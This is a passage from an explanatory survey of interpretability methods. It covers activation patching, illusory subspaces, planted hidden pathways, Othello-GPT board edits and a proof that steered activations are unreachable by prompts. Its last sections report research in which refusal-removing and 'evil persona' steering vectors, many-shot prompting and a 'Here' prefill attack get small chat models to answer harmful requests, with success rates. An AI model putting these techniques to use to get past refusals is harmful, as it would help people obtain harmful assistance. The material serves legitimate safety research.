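Both patches change the answer from B to A. In case 1, the whole score comes from unit 3, which outputs zero on all four natural states. Its weighted sum rises above zero only when the patch pushes h₄ down to −0.5, a value that h₄ never takes naturally. In case 2, the score comes from unit 1 and is 0.25, the same as unit 1 gives for the first natural A state. Someone who recorded only the answers would count both patches as successes, even though case 1, which has the higher score, is misleading.

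Even in case 2, a third of the input that drives unit 1 (0.25 out of 0.75) comes from h₄, which is zero in both natural A states. Without h₄'s contribution, the unit would output zero.

Grant and colleagues check their explanation by moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The network then stops answering A, which they take as confirmation that the hidden pathway caused the flip. But the same step also undoes the flip in case 2, where unit 3 played no part. Both patched states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This point is halfway between the two natural A states and scores exactly zero. A mixture of natural states need not behave like any of them, so this check is too strict to tell the two cases apart.

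### When leaving the natural states does harm

A patched state is divergent if it lies outside the set of states that natural inputs produce. Divergence is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states for some answer fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). If a researcher takes the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the patched state is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes guarantee that such patches stay inside.

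They also found divergence in real models. They tested mean-difference patching, DAS in the setting of the Alpaca study, and sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries that rebuild an activation from a small number of features. With all three, the difference between patched and natural states was larger than the difference between two sets of natural states.

Often this does no harm. If W is the next layer's table of weights and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

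W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,

and the next layer computes exactly what it would have computed without v. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. They call it pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, as in case 1, or when it changes the network's behavior in situations that the researcher did not test.

They extend the example to illustrate the second kind of harm. The network now has a third possible answer, C, and receives a signal v₄ from elsewhere in the context. The score for A is the sum of units 1 and 2 plus half of unit 3, the score for B is always 0.25, and the score for C is unit 3 plus v₄ − 1. After the case 1 patch, A and B both score 0.25, and the network picks A because it comes first in the list. But C scores v₄ − 0.5, so it wins when v₄ exceeds 0.75. In the natural states, C cannot win until v₄ exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tests the patch only when v₄ is low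 will see the answer change from B to A and will not know that the same patch gives C when v₄ is 1.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. Case 1 is good evidence that adding this vector makes the network answer A, but poor evidence about how the network recognizes an A when nobody intervenes.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown how a search such as DAS can find a hidden pathway. Their smallest example takes a number x, turns it into three hidden activations, and outputs x again:

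h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The activation h₃ carries the input to the output. h₁ has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call that direction disconnected. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is zero for every input, so they call it dormant.

Suppose the base input is 3 and the donor input is 7. Patching h₃ gives the state (3, 0, 7) and the output 7, as expected. Patching along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ instead sets h₁ + h₂ to its donor value of 7 and leaves h₁ − h₂ at its base value of 3, so h₁ becomes 5 and h₂ becomes 2. The state is then (5, 2, 3), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, although h₃ still holds the base input.

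Both patched states are divergent, since h₁ and h₃ are equal in every natural state. Patching h₃ is harmless because the mismatched h₁ does not affect the output. The diagonal patch works only because it activates h₂. It takes the difference between the two inputs from a direction that cannot affect the output, and transmits it through a direction that never varies without intervention. The misleading links between gender and verb agreement arose similarly, except that in that case the model uses the second direction on ordinary sentences.

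Transformers have plenty of room for such combinations inside their MLPs. Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden activations and compresses them into 768 numbers before writing to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on anything later. If the patch gives a disconnected and a dormant direction equal weight, the MLP's output changes by

½ (d_donor − d_base) · W_out v_dormant,

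where d is the position of each state along the disconnected direction and W_out is the table of weights that does the compressing.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in the indirect-object task. They used DAS to find a single direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, once in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream just after layer 8. The MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but the original circuit study found that it contributes little. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. A value above 100% means the patched model favors the wrong name on average, which is the intended effect, and a negative value means the patch increased the logit difference in favor of the right name.

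| What the researchers patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole site | −8% | 123.6% |

The three numbers are similar for the residual stream. For the MLP, removing a part that cannot influence the output removes most of the effect, and patching the whole MLP has the opposite effect. One would expect these MLP results if the disconnected part supplied the difference between the prompts and the rest transmitted it. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the part cannot directly affect where the name movers attend. The test sentences had different names, objects and templates from the training sentences, so the MLP result is not ordinary overfitting.

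The same pattern appeared when they patched one direction to make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They use it to explain why small changes to an MLP's weights can replace a fact in a language model, even in layers that do not seem to store it. On their account, the edit creates an active pathway through the MLP, so its success is little evidence of where the fact was stored.

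### A dispute over how common the illusion is

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. They argue that any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream should contain one, because this requires only a hidden direction that varies with the signal and another that can push the output the right way. What the MLP has learned hardly matters, and they even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing its weights with random numbers.

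Their critics included all five researchers behind the Alpaca study. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under the technical definition, so the method can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way the experiments trained and evaluated the directions. (These were not two separate camps. Atticus Geiger signed the reply and is also an author of the conference version of the criticized paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).)

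The three-activation network gives some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the axes of its hidden layer can make the diagonal take over the role of h₃, so calling h₃ the true carrier depends on a choice of axes. They answer that in a transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, which seem to do different jobs. That assumption is reasonable, but a patching experiment cannot establish it.

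Both sides could cite the result with random weights. The effect does not need a computation that the MLP has learned, which is why Makelov and colleagues call it an illusion, but the result also shows how much a search with enough freedom can find. Neither position was easy to test, because in an ordinary model nobody knows which successful patches worked by the wrong route.

### Building the wrong route on purpose

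In the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in language models. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model continues phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the other, it continues sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Each intervention changed the residual stream at one token and counted as successful if the model switched to the other answer.

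Each planted unit reads the input x to a later MLP and computes

a = max(0, u · x − b),

where u is a fixed direction and b is slightly larger than u · x on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit therefore outputs zero on every benchmark prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes x beyond b, the unit switches on and shifts the answer. Exceeding b by a typical amount of natural variation (one standard deviation) moves the logit difference by about 3, nearly GPT-2 small's whole average margin on the indirect-object task.

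Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time and connected them to the output in four ways. The units were entirely new, added their signal to one existing neuron, spread it over 64 existing neurons, or spread it over 128 existing neurons while keeping each neuron within its natural range. In the last design, only the combination of the neurons' values is new.

They then ran each intervention with the pathways on and again with them off. An intervention had succeeded by the wrong route if it produced the intended answer with the pathways on but not with them off. In all, they ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

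### Distance from natural states is a poor warning

An obvious way to catch wrong-route successes is to measure how far the patched state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored this and other methods by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-route success gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Below 0.5, the method tends to give genuine successes the higher warning scores.

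On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-route successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking shift can change the answer through a planted pathway, while changing it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger shift. Reversing the score would not fix the method, because the score was close to chance on the verb task in both Pythia models.

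Across all interventions, including failed ones, distance predicted better than chance whether the planted units supplied most of the margin. But this relationship disappears or reverses among the successful interventions, which are the ones researchers base their claims on.

### Looking at what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own method looks at the layers after the site. For every later MLP neuron they record the range of values it takes in natural runs that end in the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while forcing each neuron to stay within its range. If LD is the original logit difference and LD_clamped is the difference after this step, the score is

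(margin lost by clamping) / (typical natural margin) = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD(x)|.

In the two-layer example, unit 3 is always 0 in the natural A states, unit 1 lies between 0 and 0.25, and unit 2 lies between 0 and 0.5. Clamping the units to these ranges removes the whole score in case 1 but leaves it unchanged in case 2, so it distinguishes the two cases, which moving the state back towards natural ones could not do.

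| Warning score | Some units leave their natural range | All units stay in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state at the site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Margin lost when clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activity towards similar natural runs | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The table gives the range of AUROC across models and tasks. The high scores for clamping in the middle column are weaker evidence than they look, because Liu and Chen designed those pathways to be visible in single neurons. For entirely new units, clamping is almost the same as switching the pathway off, and Liu and Chen used switching it off to define the right answer. They treat these results as a sanity check.

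In the right-hand column, which is the real test, clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the later activity towards natural combinations before clamping raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on the Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but none of the methods worked reliably on Qwen's gender task. Small differences between methods deserve little weight, because when Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, some of the scores among successful interventions changed by as much as 0.21.

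### Trained searches find the planted route

Training a direction to produce the right answers makes the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that had visible units. On the gender task, 81–100% of DAS's successes got most of their margin from those pathways. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, where the model's own signal was strong, but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

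They also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the 32 directions along which the site's activations vary most, or the direction DAS had found in the original model. If the real signal lies in those directions, the restricted search should fail. It still changed the answer in 8–26% of the gender examples, mostly through planted pathways. High interchange intervention accuracy in such a model is not evidence of how the model normally works.

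These percentages apply to models in which someone planted a convenient route that a search can find. They don't measure how often training produces such routes.

### Ordinary models, and an exception

Liu and Chen applied the clamping check to the same models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspect if clamping removed more than one typical natural margin. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B. Even the restricted search usually passed the check. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the single most variable direction and the original DAS direction excluded, the search succeeded on 24–33% of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspect. The real signal probably extends beyond a few directions, so excluding some still leaves a genuine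 route.

The exception was the restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B. On the verb task, 49 of its 154 successes were suspect when it excluded one of the most variable directions, and 47 of 155 when it excluded four, about 30% in both cases. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All the suspect successes occurred at the last token in layer 20 and involved neurons that are active on ordinary prompts but that the patch had pushed outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true route in an unmodified model and later layers can compensate for the clamping.

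The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about wrong routes that push single neurons out of their usual range. In models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94% of wrong-route successes of that kind, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention heads.

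These results also don't settle the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and their critics. Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had already argued that illusions are less likely because everything written at a token position passes through it. Their strongest example of an illusion was inside an MLP, so an equivalent test of MLP activations would bear on the disagreement more directly.

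### Keeping interventions close to natural states

Makelov and colleagues recommend the simplest precaution, which is to intervene on the residual stream and check the direction by means other than its effect on the answer. For an MLP, this includes removing the disconnected part of the direction and testing whether the effect remains.

Another option is to change how the search is trained, as Grant and colleagues do by adding a penalty that grows with the distance between the patched state and the average of natural states in which the relevant variables have the intended values. In the Alpaca setting, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty also produced directions that transferred better to classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues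 warn that hidden pathways may remain even when the distance shrinks. Liu and Chen's results support this warning, since the patched states that gave right answers by the wrong route were often the closest to natural states.

Liu and Chen therefore put the penalty on activity downstream of the site. On the gender task in GPT-2 small, with visible planted units, the share of DAS successes that relied mostly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. So the search could find the model's own route when training discouraged the planted one. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, where 92–100% of the remaining successes still came through planted pathways. Liu and Chen have not tried it on the larger models.

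Steering has its own version of the problem, because a straight line between two natural states can pass through states that no ordinary input produces. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, avoid this by following the curve on which the natural states lie. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. The curve is a loop with the days in order. Linear steering from h₀ to h₁ uses

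h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁,

with t running from 0 to 1. Manifold steering instead turns the two endpoints into positions u₀ and u₁ on the curve, moves between those positions, and uses a function s to turn each one back into activations:

h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁).

As Wurgaft and colleagues moved the state from Monday to Thursday along the loop, the model's probability shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-neighboring days, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. They added up how far the output probabilities strayed from those in ordinary runs. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the loop and 0.93 along the line. Over four tasks, involving days, months, letters and ages, following the curve instead of the line reduced the total by a factor of 2.8 on average.

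They also worked in the other direction, starting from a path through natural output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the loop fairly well (R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line). This is good evidence that the loop is related to how the model produces its answers, and it makes manifold steering a better tool for moving a model smoothly between answers.

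Wurgaft and colleagues' result is weaker evidence that steering along the curve uses the model's normal route. They measure success by how natural the outputs look, and a hidden pathway can produce natural-looking outputs. The curve also runs through and between averages, and in the two-layer example the average of two natural A states did not count as an A. They could address both concerns by checking whether later neurons behave the same way along the curve as in ordinary runs.

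### What a matching answer supports

Case 1 and the diagonal patch are good evidence that a researcher can control the output from that site. Someone who only wants to steer the model may not care which route the effect takes, as long as she has tested the intervention in enough contexts to catch surprises like the switch to C.

A matching answer is much weaker evidence about the usual mechanism. Researchers intervene because a network's ordinary outputs don't settle which mechanism produced them. But the layers after the intervention site can also produce the same output by several routes, so the answer alone doesn't show which route the network used. Comparing several predicted outcomes narrows the possibilities, as in the price task, but a search trained on those outcomes can find a hidden pathway that produces them.

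Recording the later layers shows whether the units carrying the effect behave as they do in ordinary runs, which the model's answer cannot show. But the comparison is limited by which ordinary runs it includes. Liu and Chen's pathways are inactive on sentences built from a few templates, and some of them might become active on other text. Such a pathway would be part of how the model really behaves, though not on the sentences the experiment was meant to explain.

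## Othello positions no game produces and steered states no prompt produces

Putting a network into a state that no input produces can activate a hidden pathway, but some questions can't be answered without such a state. The best-known example involves a small network and the board game Othello.

### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the center. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, and the trapped discs change color.

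Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, and the network learned to predict the next square. The training data included neither the rules nor the board.

After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues trained a network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves.

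The network might produce legal moves by tracking the board, or by relying on many correlations between earlier moves and legal next ones. Li and colleagues looked for a board by training probes to read each square's contents from the activations. Small non-linear probes got 1.7% of squares wrong in the best layer, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. The board is therefore decodable, but the network might not use it.

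### Editing one disc

To test for use, Li and colleagues changed the activations at the latest move until the probe read a board with one disc's color reversed. If x is the activation vector and L measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board, each step of the change is

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α is the step size. They edited the activations after layer 4 and again after every later layer, because later layers also draw on states that a single edit leaves alone. In one example, the next layer turned the edited disc back to its original color, and the reversals stopped only after further edits. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that several layers may build the board and use it at the same time. A probe can then read the board from one layer, but controlling it may take edits at several.

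Suppose it is black's turn and a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black may play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the researcher edits the white disc to black, that row has no white disc left to trap, and the move becomes illegal unless it traps discs along another line. A network that uses the edited board should stop predicting the move once it is illegal.

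For each edited board, Li and colleagues counted the legal moves, N, and took the network's N most probable moves. The error is the number of illegal moves in that list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. They tested 1,000 edits to positions a legal game can reach and 1,000 to positions no legal game can reach. The baseline is the error when the unedited network's predictions are compared with the legal moves on the edited board. The last two rows come from a follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023).

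| Edit | Average error before editing | Average error after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a disc's color, reachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Reverse a disc's color, unreachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Reverse a disc's color, by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

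Every illegal move in the network's list takes the place of a legal one, so each mistake counts as two errors. An average error of 0.12 on reachable positions therefore means that at least 94% of them had no mistakes, and an average of 0.06 on unreachable positions means that at least 97% had none. The edits worked at least as well on unreachable positions as on reachable ones.

### Why the Othello test is unusually clean

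The rules of Othello determine the legal moves for any arrangement of discs, even one that no game can produce. A researcher can therefore compute the legal moves for an impossible board with a short program, without relying on the network or on anyone's judgment.

The Othello probes were also trained only to read the board, never on the moves that should follow an edit. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, trained their rotation in Alpaca to make the swaps produce the predicted answers. Li and colleagues did choose the first layer to edit by comparing results, but choosing among a few layers leaves little room to fit 2,000 answers.

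The expected answer is also specific. An edit could turn a yes into a no by accident in many ways, but an Othello edit has to make particular squares unlikely, make others likely and leave the rest unchanged. The right changes also differ from one position to the next. A hidden pathway could pass this test only by reproducing the consequences of the rules across thousands of positions, and it would then be hard to say how that pathway differed from one that used the board.

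If a position is reachable, a tester could enter a different game that leads to the same board, instead of editing the activations, and read the network's moves. But the edit also creates a conflict between the moves in the prompt and the board in the activations, which no game can do. The activations still carry traces of a game that led elsewhere, so probably no game produces exactly that state, even though the board itself is reachable.

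### Later tests of the Othello result

The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and Nanda and colleagues found that it represents each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6% of squares in the best layer, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". Li and colleagues' earlier linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong because of their labels, although the errors had suggested that the network stores the board in a non-linear form.

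Nanda and colleagues edited the model's representation of the board by adding one vector at each layer, and they could also erase discs. Othello starts with four discs and each move adds one, so there are 24 discs after 20 moves. Erasing one leaves 23, which no 20-move game can produce. All the boards with erased discs are impossible in this sense, yet these edits had the lowest error in the table.

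From about the middle of the game, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the full board could. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler shortcuts may be enough once most squares are full. Edits to the stored board still worked in late positions, with an average error of 0.11. The stored board can therefore determine the moves, but the network may also use other information in ordinary play.

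Some of a probe's accuracy on the board requires no knowledge of flips, because the list of moves shows which squares are occupied. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares probes with predictions from a summary that records who played on each square and when, but never flips a disc. Any accuracy above that level reflects the flips. By this measure, the claim that the network holds a model of the board is strongest when the probes label discs "mine" and "yours".

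Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each model had an error rate below 0.1%. Yuan and Søgaard also mapped the models' internal representations closely onto one another, which they consider much stronger evidence than the earlier probes. This mapping is good evidence that different networks arrive at similar representations. But Yuan and Søgaard did not edit those representations, so the earlier edits remain better evidence that a network uses its internal representation of the board.

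Tests that use only inputs have found limits that the probes missed. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes one by Vafa and colleagues, who studied a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. This version sometimes predicts a move after one opening and rejects it after another, even though both openings lead to the same board. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. Cao and colleagues found that it gives illegal moves little probability, although the total probability of illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58.

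*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that a model retrained to output the board often recovers only enough of it to work out the legal moves. Different boards can allow the same moves, so a network can predict moves without telling such boards apart. The score Li and colleagues used depends only on which moves are legal, so it can't detect these gaps.

### What happens when the rules change

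Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained networks of the same design on simplified versions of Othello. One version lets a player place a disc next to any of her own discs, another removes flipping, and a third does both. Probes could read the board in every network, but each simplification made edits less effective, even in a version where the legal moves still depend on the whole board.

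Brodjian and colleagues separated the edits that led to reachable boards from those that did not, and found that unreachability was not why edits failed. The version of Othello without flipping but with the usual placement rule suggests a better explanation. In that version, a disc's color depends only on its square, so a network needs to track only which squares are occupied. A probe can still report every color correctly by learning which color belongs to each square, but reversing a color in the activations may change nothing that the network uses. Although the rules still define the legal moves on the edited board, training did not require the network to follow them there.

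Brodjian and colleagues found the same separation in an artificial world of two moving discs seen through a fan of rays. Every edit was meant to move a disc to a valid position, yet steering along the probes for the discs' continuous positions failed. Replacing the network's whole state at one layer worked, using a map they had fitted from positions to activations. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the probe identified the wrong part of the activations to change.

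The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello results as evidence that language models build world models. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) concludes that the edits, including those to unreachable boards, support the narrower claim that the network acquired a representation of the board and that this representation has a role in its predictions. A further argument is needed to show that the network understands Othello.

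### Why steering almost never lands on a prompt's state

No rules specify how a language model should respond from a state that no prompt produces, so if a steered model answers a harmful request, there is no correct response to compare with. It therefore matters whether any prompt could have produced the same state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely none could.

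Prompts are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are only countably many of them, and finitely many if their length is limited. Activations vary continuously, so the states that prompts produce are isolated points. The map from prompts to activations is therefore not surjective, meaning there are activations that no prompt produces.

Even if no prompt produces a steered state exactly, that alone doesn't show that steering lands in a gap between the states prompts do produce. Suppose ten prompts produce ten points on a line. A shift moves one point exactly onto another only if it equals the difference between them, and there are at most 90 such differences, counting both directions. A shift drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of equaling any of them.

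But researchers don't choose steering vectors at random. They usually use a mean-difference vector, the average state on one set of prompts minus the average on another. If each set contained just one prompt, adding this vector to the second prompt's state would give exactly the first prompt's state. The theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set, and the proof has to exclude coincidences among the averages.

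Let Θ stand for all the model's parameters, t_i for the token at position i, and F for the calculation that produces a state from the earlier states and the current token. The steered states are

r̃_i = F(r̃_1, …, r̃_{i−1}, t_i; Θ) + λv(Θ),

where v is the steering vector and λ its strength. For another prompt whose natural state at position k is r_k, define

g(Θ) = ‖r_k − r̃_i‖².

The function g is zero exactly when the other prompt reproduces the steered state. If the network uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, F is real-analytic in the parameters, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near any point. The steering vector is a combination of averages of such functions, so g is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw of the parameters has zero probability of landing in. For example, x² − 1 is zero at only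 two points on the line.

Mishra and colleagues therefore need only one setting of the parameters at which g is above zero. When i and k differ, they set everything to zero except the vectors P_i and P_k that mark the two positions. The difference between the states is then

(1 − ζ_k)P_k − (1 + ζ_i)P_i,

where ζ_k is the share of prompts of length k in the first set minus their share in the second, and ζ_i is the same for length i. This is zero only if every prompt in the first set has length k and every prompt in the second has length i. They construct other settings for prompts that differ in other ways. Each coincidence has probability zero, so the total over all prompts and positions is also zero.

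The method comes from Nikolaou and colleagues, who proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that distinct prompts almost surely produce distinct states. "Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the initial parameters. They also showed that the result holds after any finite number of gradient-descent steps, which Mishra and colleagues rely on to cover trained models. If someone designs a steering vector so that the steered state matches a natural state at one token, the steered state at the next token almost surely won't match one.

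### The assumptions

One assumption is that, within each of the two sets, no token position holds the same token in every prompt. Mishra and colleagues consider this true of all practical sets. But chat models usually wrap every prompt in the same markers, so the prompts share tokens at the start and often at the end. The proof looks repairable, because if both sets end with the same marker, the shared part cancels when the averages are subtracted, and the proof still needs only one setting of the parameters at which the two states differ.

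The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. With rounding, a steered state could match one that a prompt produces, though this is presumably very rare. Mishra and colleagues leave this case to future work, but their searches gave similar results on a heavily rounded version of one model.

### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used a vector that removes refusal and another that produces an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

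They first tried to recover prompts from states with SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues. It tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded state, fixes that token, and moves to the next position. On natural states, it recovered the original prompts. On steered states, it found no match even for the first token, for any model or prompt. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so this search did not test longer prompts.

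They then tried longer prompts, placing up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. In the Llama model, 32 to 64 examples were often enough to get past the refusal, but the distance between the prompted and steered states was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more. The distance did not fall in the other two models either. Many-shot prompting therefore seems to reach a similar result through different internal states.

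### Exact equality and similar behavior

Mishra and colleagues write in a caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". The theorem doesn't show this, because it concerns states rather than behavior, and one of their own experiments is a counterexample. They put the steered response in the prompt and told the Llama model to copy it. The model reproduced the text word for word, though its activations at those positions still differed from the steered ones.

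Exact equality is also a very demanding standard. The theorem for random vectors holds however small the vectors are, so adding one too small to change any answer still produces a state that almost surely matches no prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that distinct prompts almost surely differ even in their output probabilities, so by this standard two versions of a request that differ by one comma would not produce the same behavior.

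For most purposes, we want to know whether some prompt produces a state near the steered one with the same effect. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work, but their results show that distance alone doesn't tell us whether two states have the same effect. The natural state closest to the steered one usually came from the original prompt, which the model refused, while the many-shot prompts that got past the refusal produced states further away.

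*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) shows how to describe prompting and steering in the same terms. It takes a response that a model wrote after a prompt with extra instructions, and compares the activations on that response with and without the instructions in the prompt. The difference, Δ, is the intervention that would have had the same effect as the instructions. Δ varies from token to token, whereas ordinary steering adds the same λv at every token. It remains open whether any prompt has a Δ close enough to λv, in the directions that later layers use, to produce the same output probabilities.

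To answer it, a researcher could search for the prompt q that minimizes

D(q) = average over response tokens of KL(steered probabilities ‖ probabilities after q),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the smallest D(q) were no larger than the difference between two paraphrases of one request, the steered behavior would be reachable for practical purposes. Checking whether later neurons behave alike in the two runs would show whether the mechanism matches too.

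A successful search would settle the question, but a failed one might only mean that the search was poor. Mishra and colleagues also optimized sequences of vectors to place before the prompt, without requiring them to match real tokens. These sequences failed to reproduce the steered responses too, even though the theorem does not cover such inputs. Showing that no prompt comes close would require checking every prompt or proving a bound. Othello-GPT would be a good place to start, because short games are few enough to list. For each edited state, a researcher could find the nearest state that any short game produces and see whether the network predicts the same moves from both.

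### What an unreachable state is evidence of

The Othello edits are evidence about mechanism. A network that relies on correlations between moves and a network that uses a stored board might agree on every legal game, just as the OR and AND networks agreed on every input. Their predictions differ when the board conflicts with the list of moves, and only an edit creates that conflict. Such conflicts never occur in play, but this doesn't weaken the evidence, because the claim is about how the network chooses moves in ordinary games. The evidence does depend on the later layers processing the edited state in their usual way. After the edits, the network's predictions match the rules in many positions, which is good evidence that the later layers are working as usual. Checks this strong are rarely available for language models.

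Predicting how a model will behave for its users requires different evidence. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple attack that makes a model begin its response with "Here". The table gives the share of 572 harmful requests that each model answered without a stock refusal phrase.

| Model | No attack | "Here" attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
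| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to resist changes to its activations | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

In the first three models, steering exposed a weakness that a much simpler attack could also exploit. In the last one, steering still worked on 91% of requests, but the simple attack never worked. This is a reason to doubt that steering results carry over to users who can only send text, but it is weak evidence that such users could never succeed, because they could try many other attacks. The same uncertainty applies when researchers steer a model to make it act as if it were deployed. Researchers have also used internal access to put a bound on how many failures are missed by testing with inputs.

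It also matters who can intervene. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can add the steering vector, so the 91% directly measures what an attacker can do. If users can only send text, the figure is a reason for the developer to search for prompts with the same effect, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that search to fail.

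## Reading the effect inside Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of at its output

The researchers who studied GPT-2's circuits, Alpaca and Othello-GPT mostly judged an intervention by the answer the network gave afterwards, which is what lets a skeptic call interventions behavioral tests. But an intervention also changes the activations between the site and the output, and researchers can measure those instead. Let m(s′, x) be the activations at some later layer after the researcher puts the state s′ at the site, and let r be the computation after that layer. The output is then

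g(s′, x) = r(m(s′, x), x).

Two interventions can have the same effect on g but different effects on m, so measuring m can reveal differences that don't appear in the output. Although m is only a shorter network with its own outputs, a tester who sees just prompts and answers never observes those outputs.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) measured inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the effects of their interventions.

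### Attribution graphs

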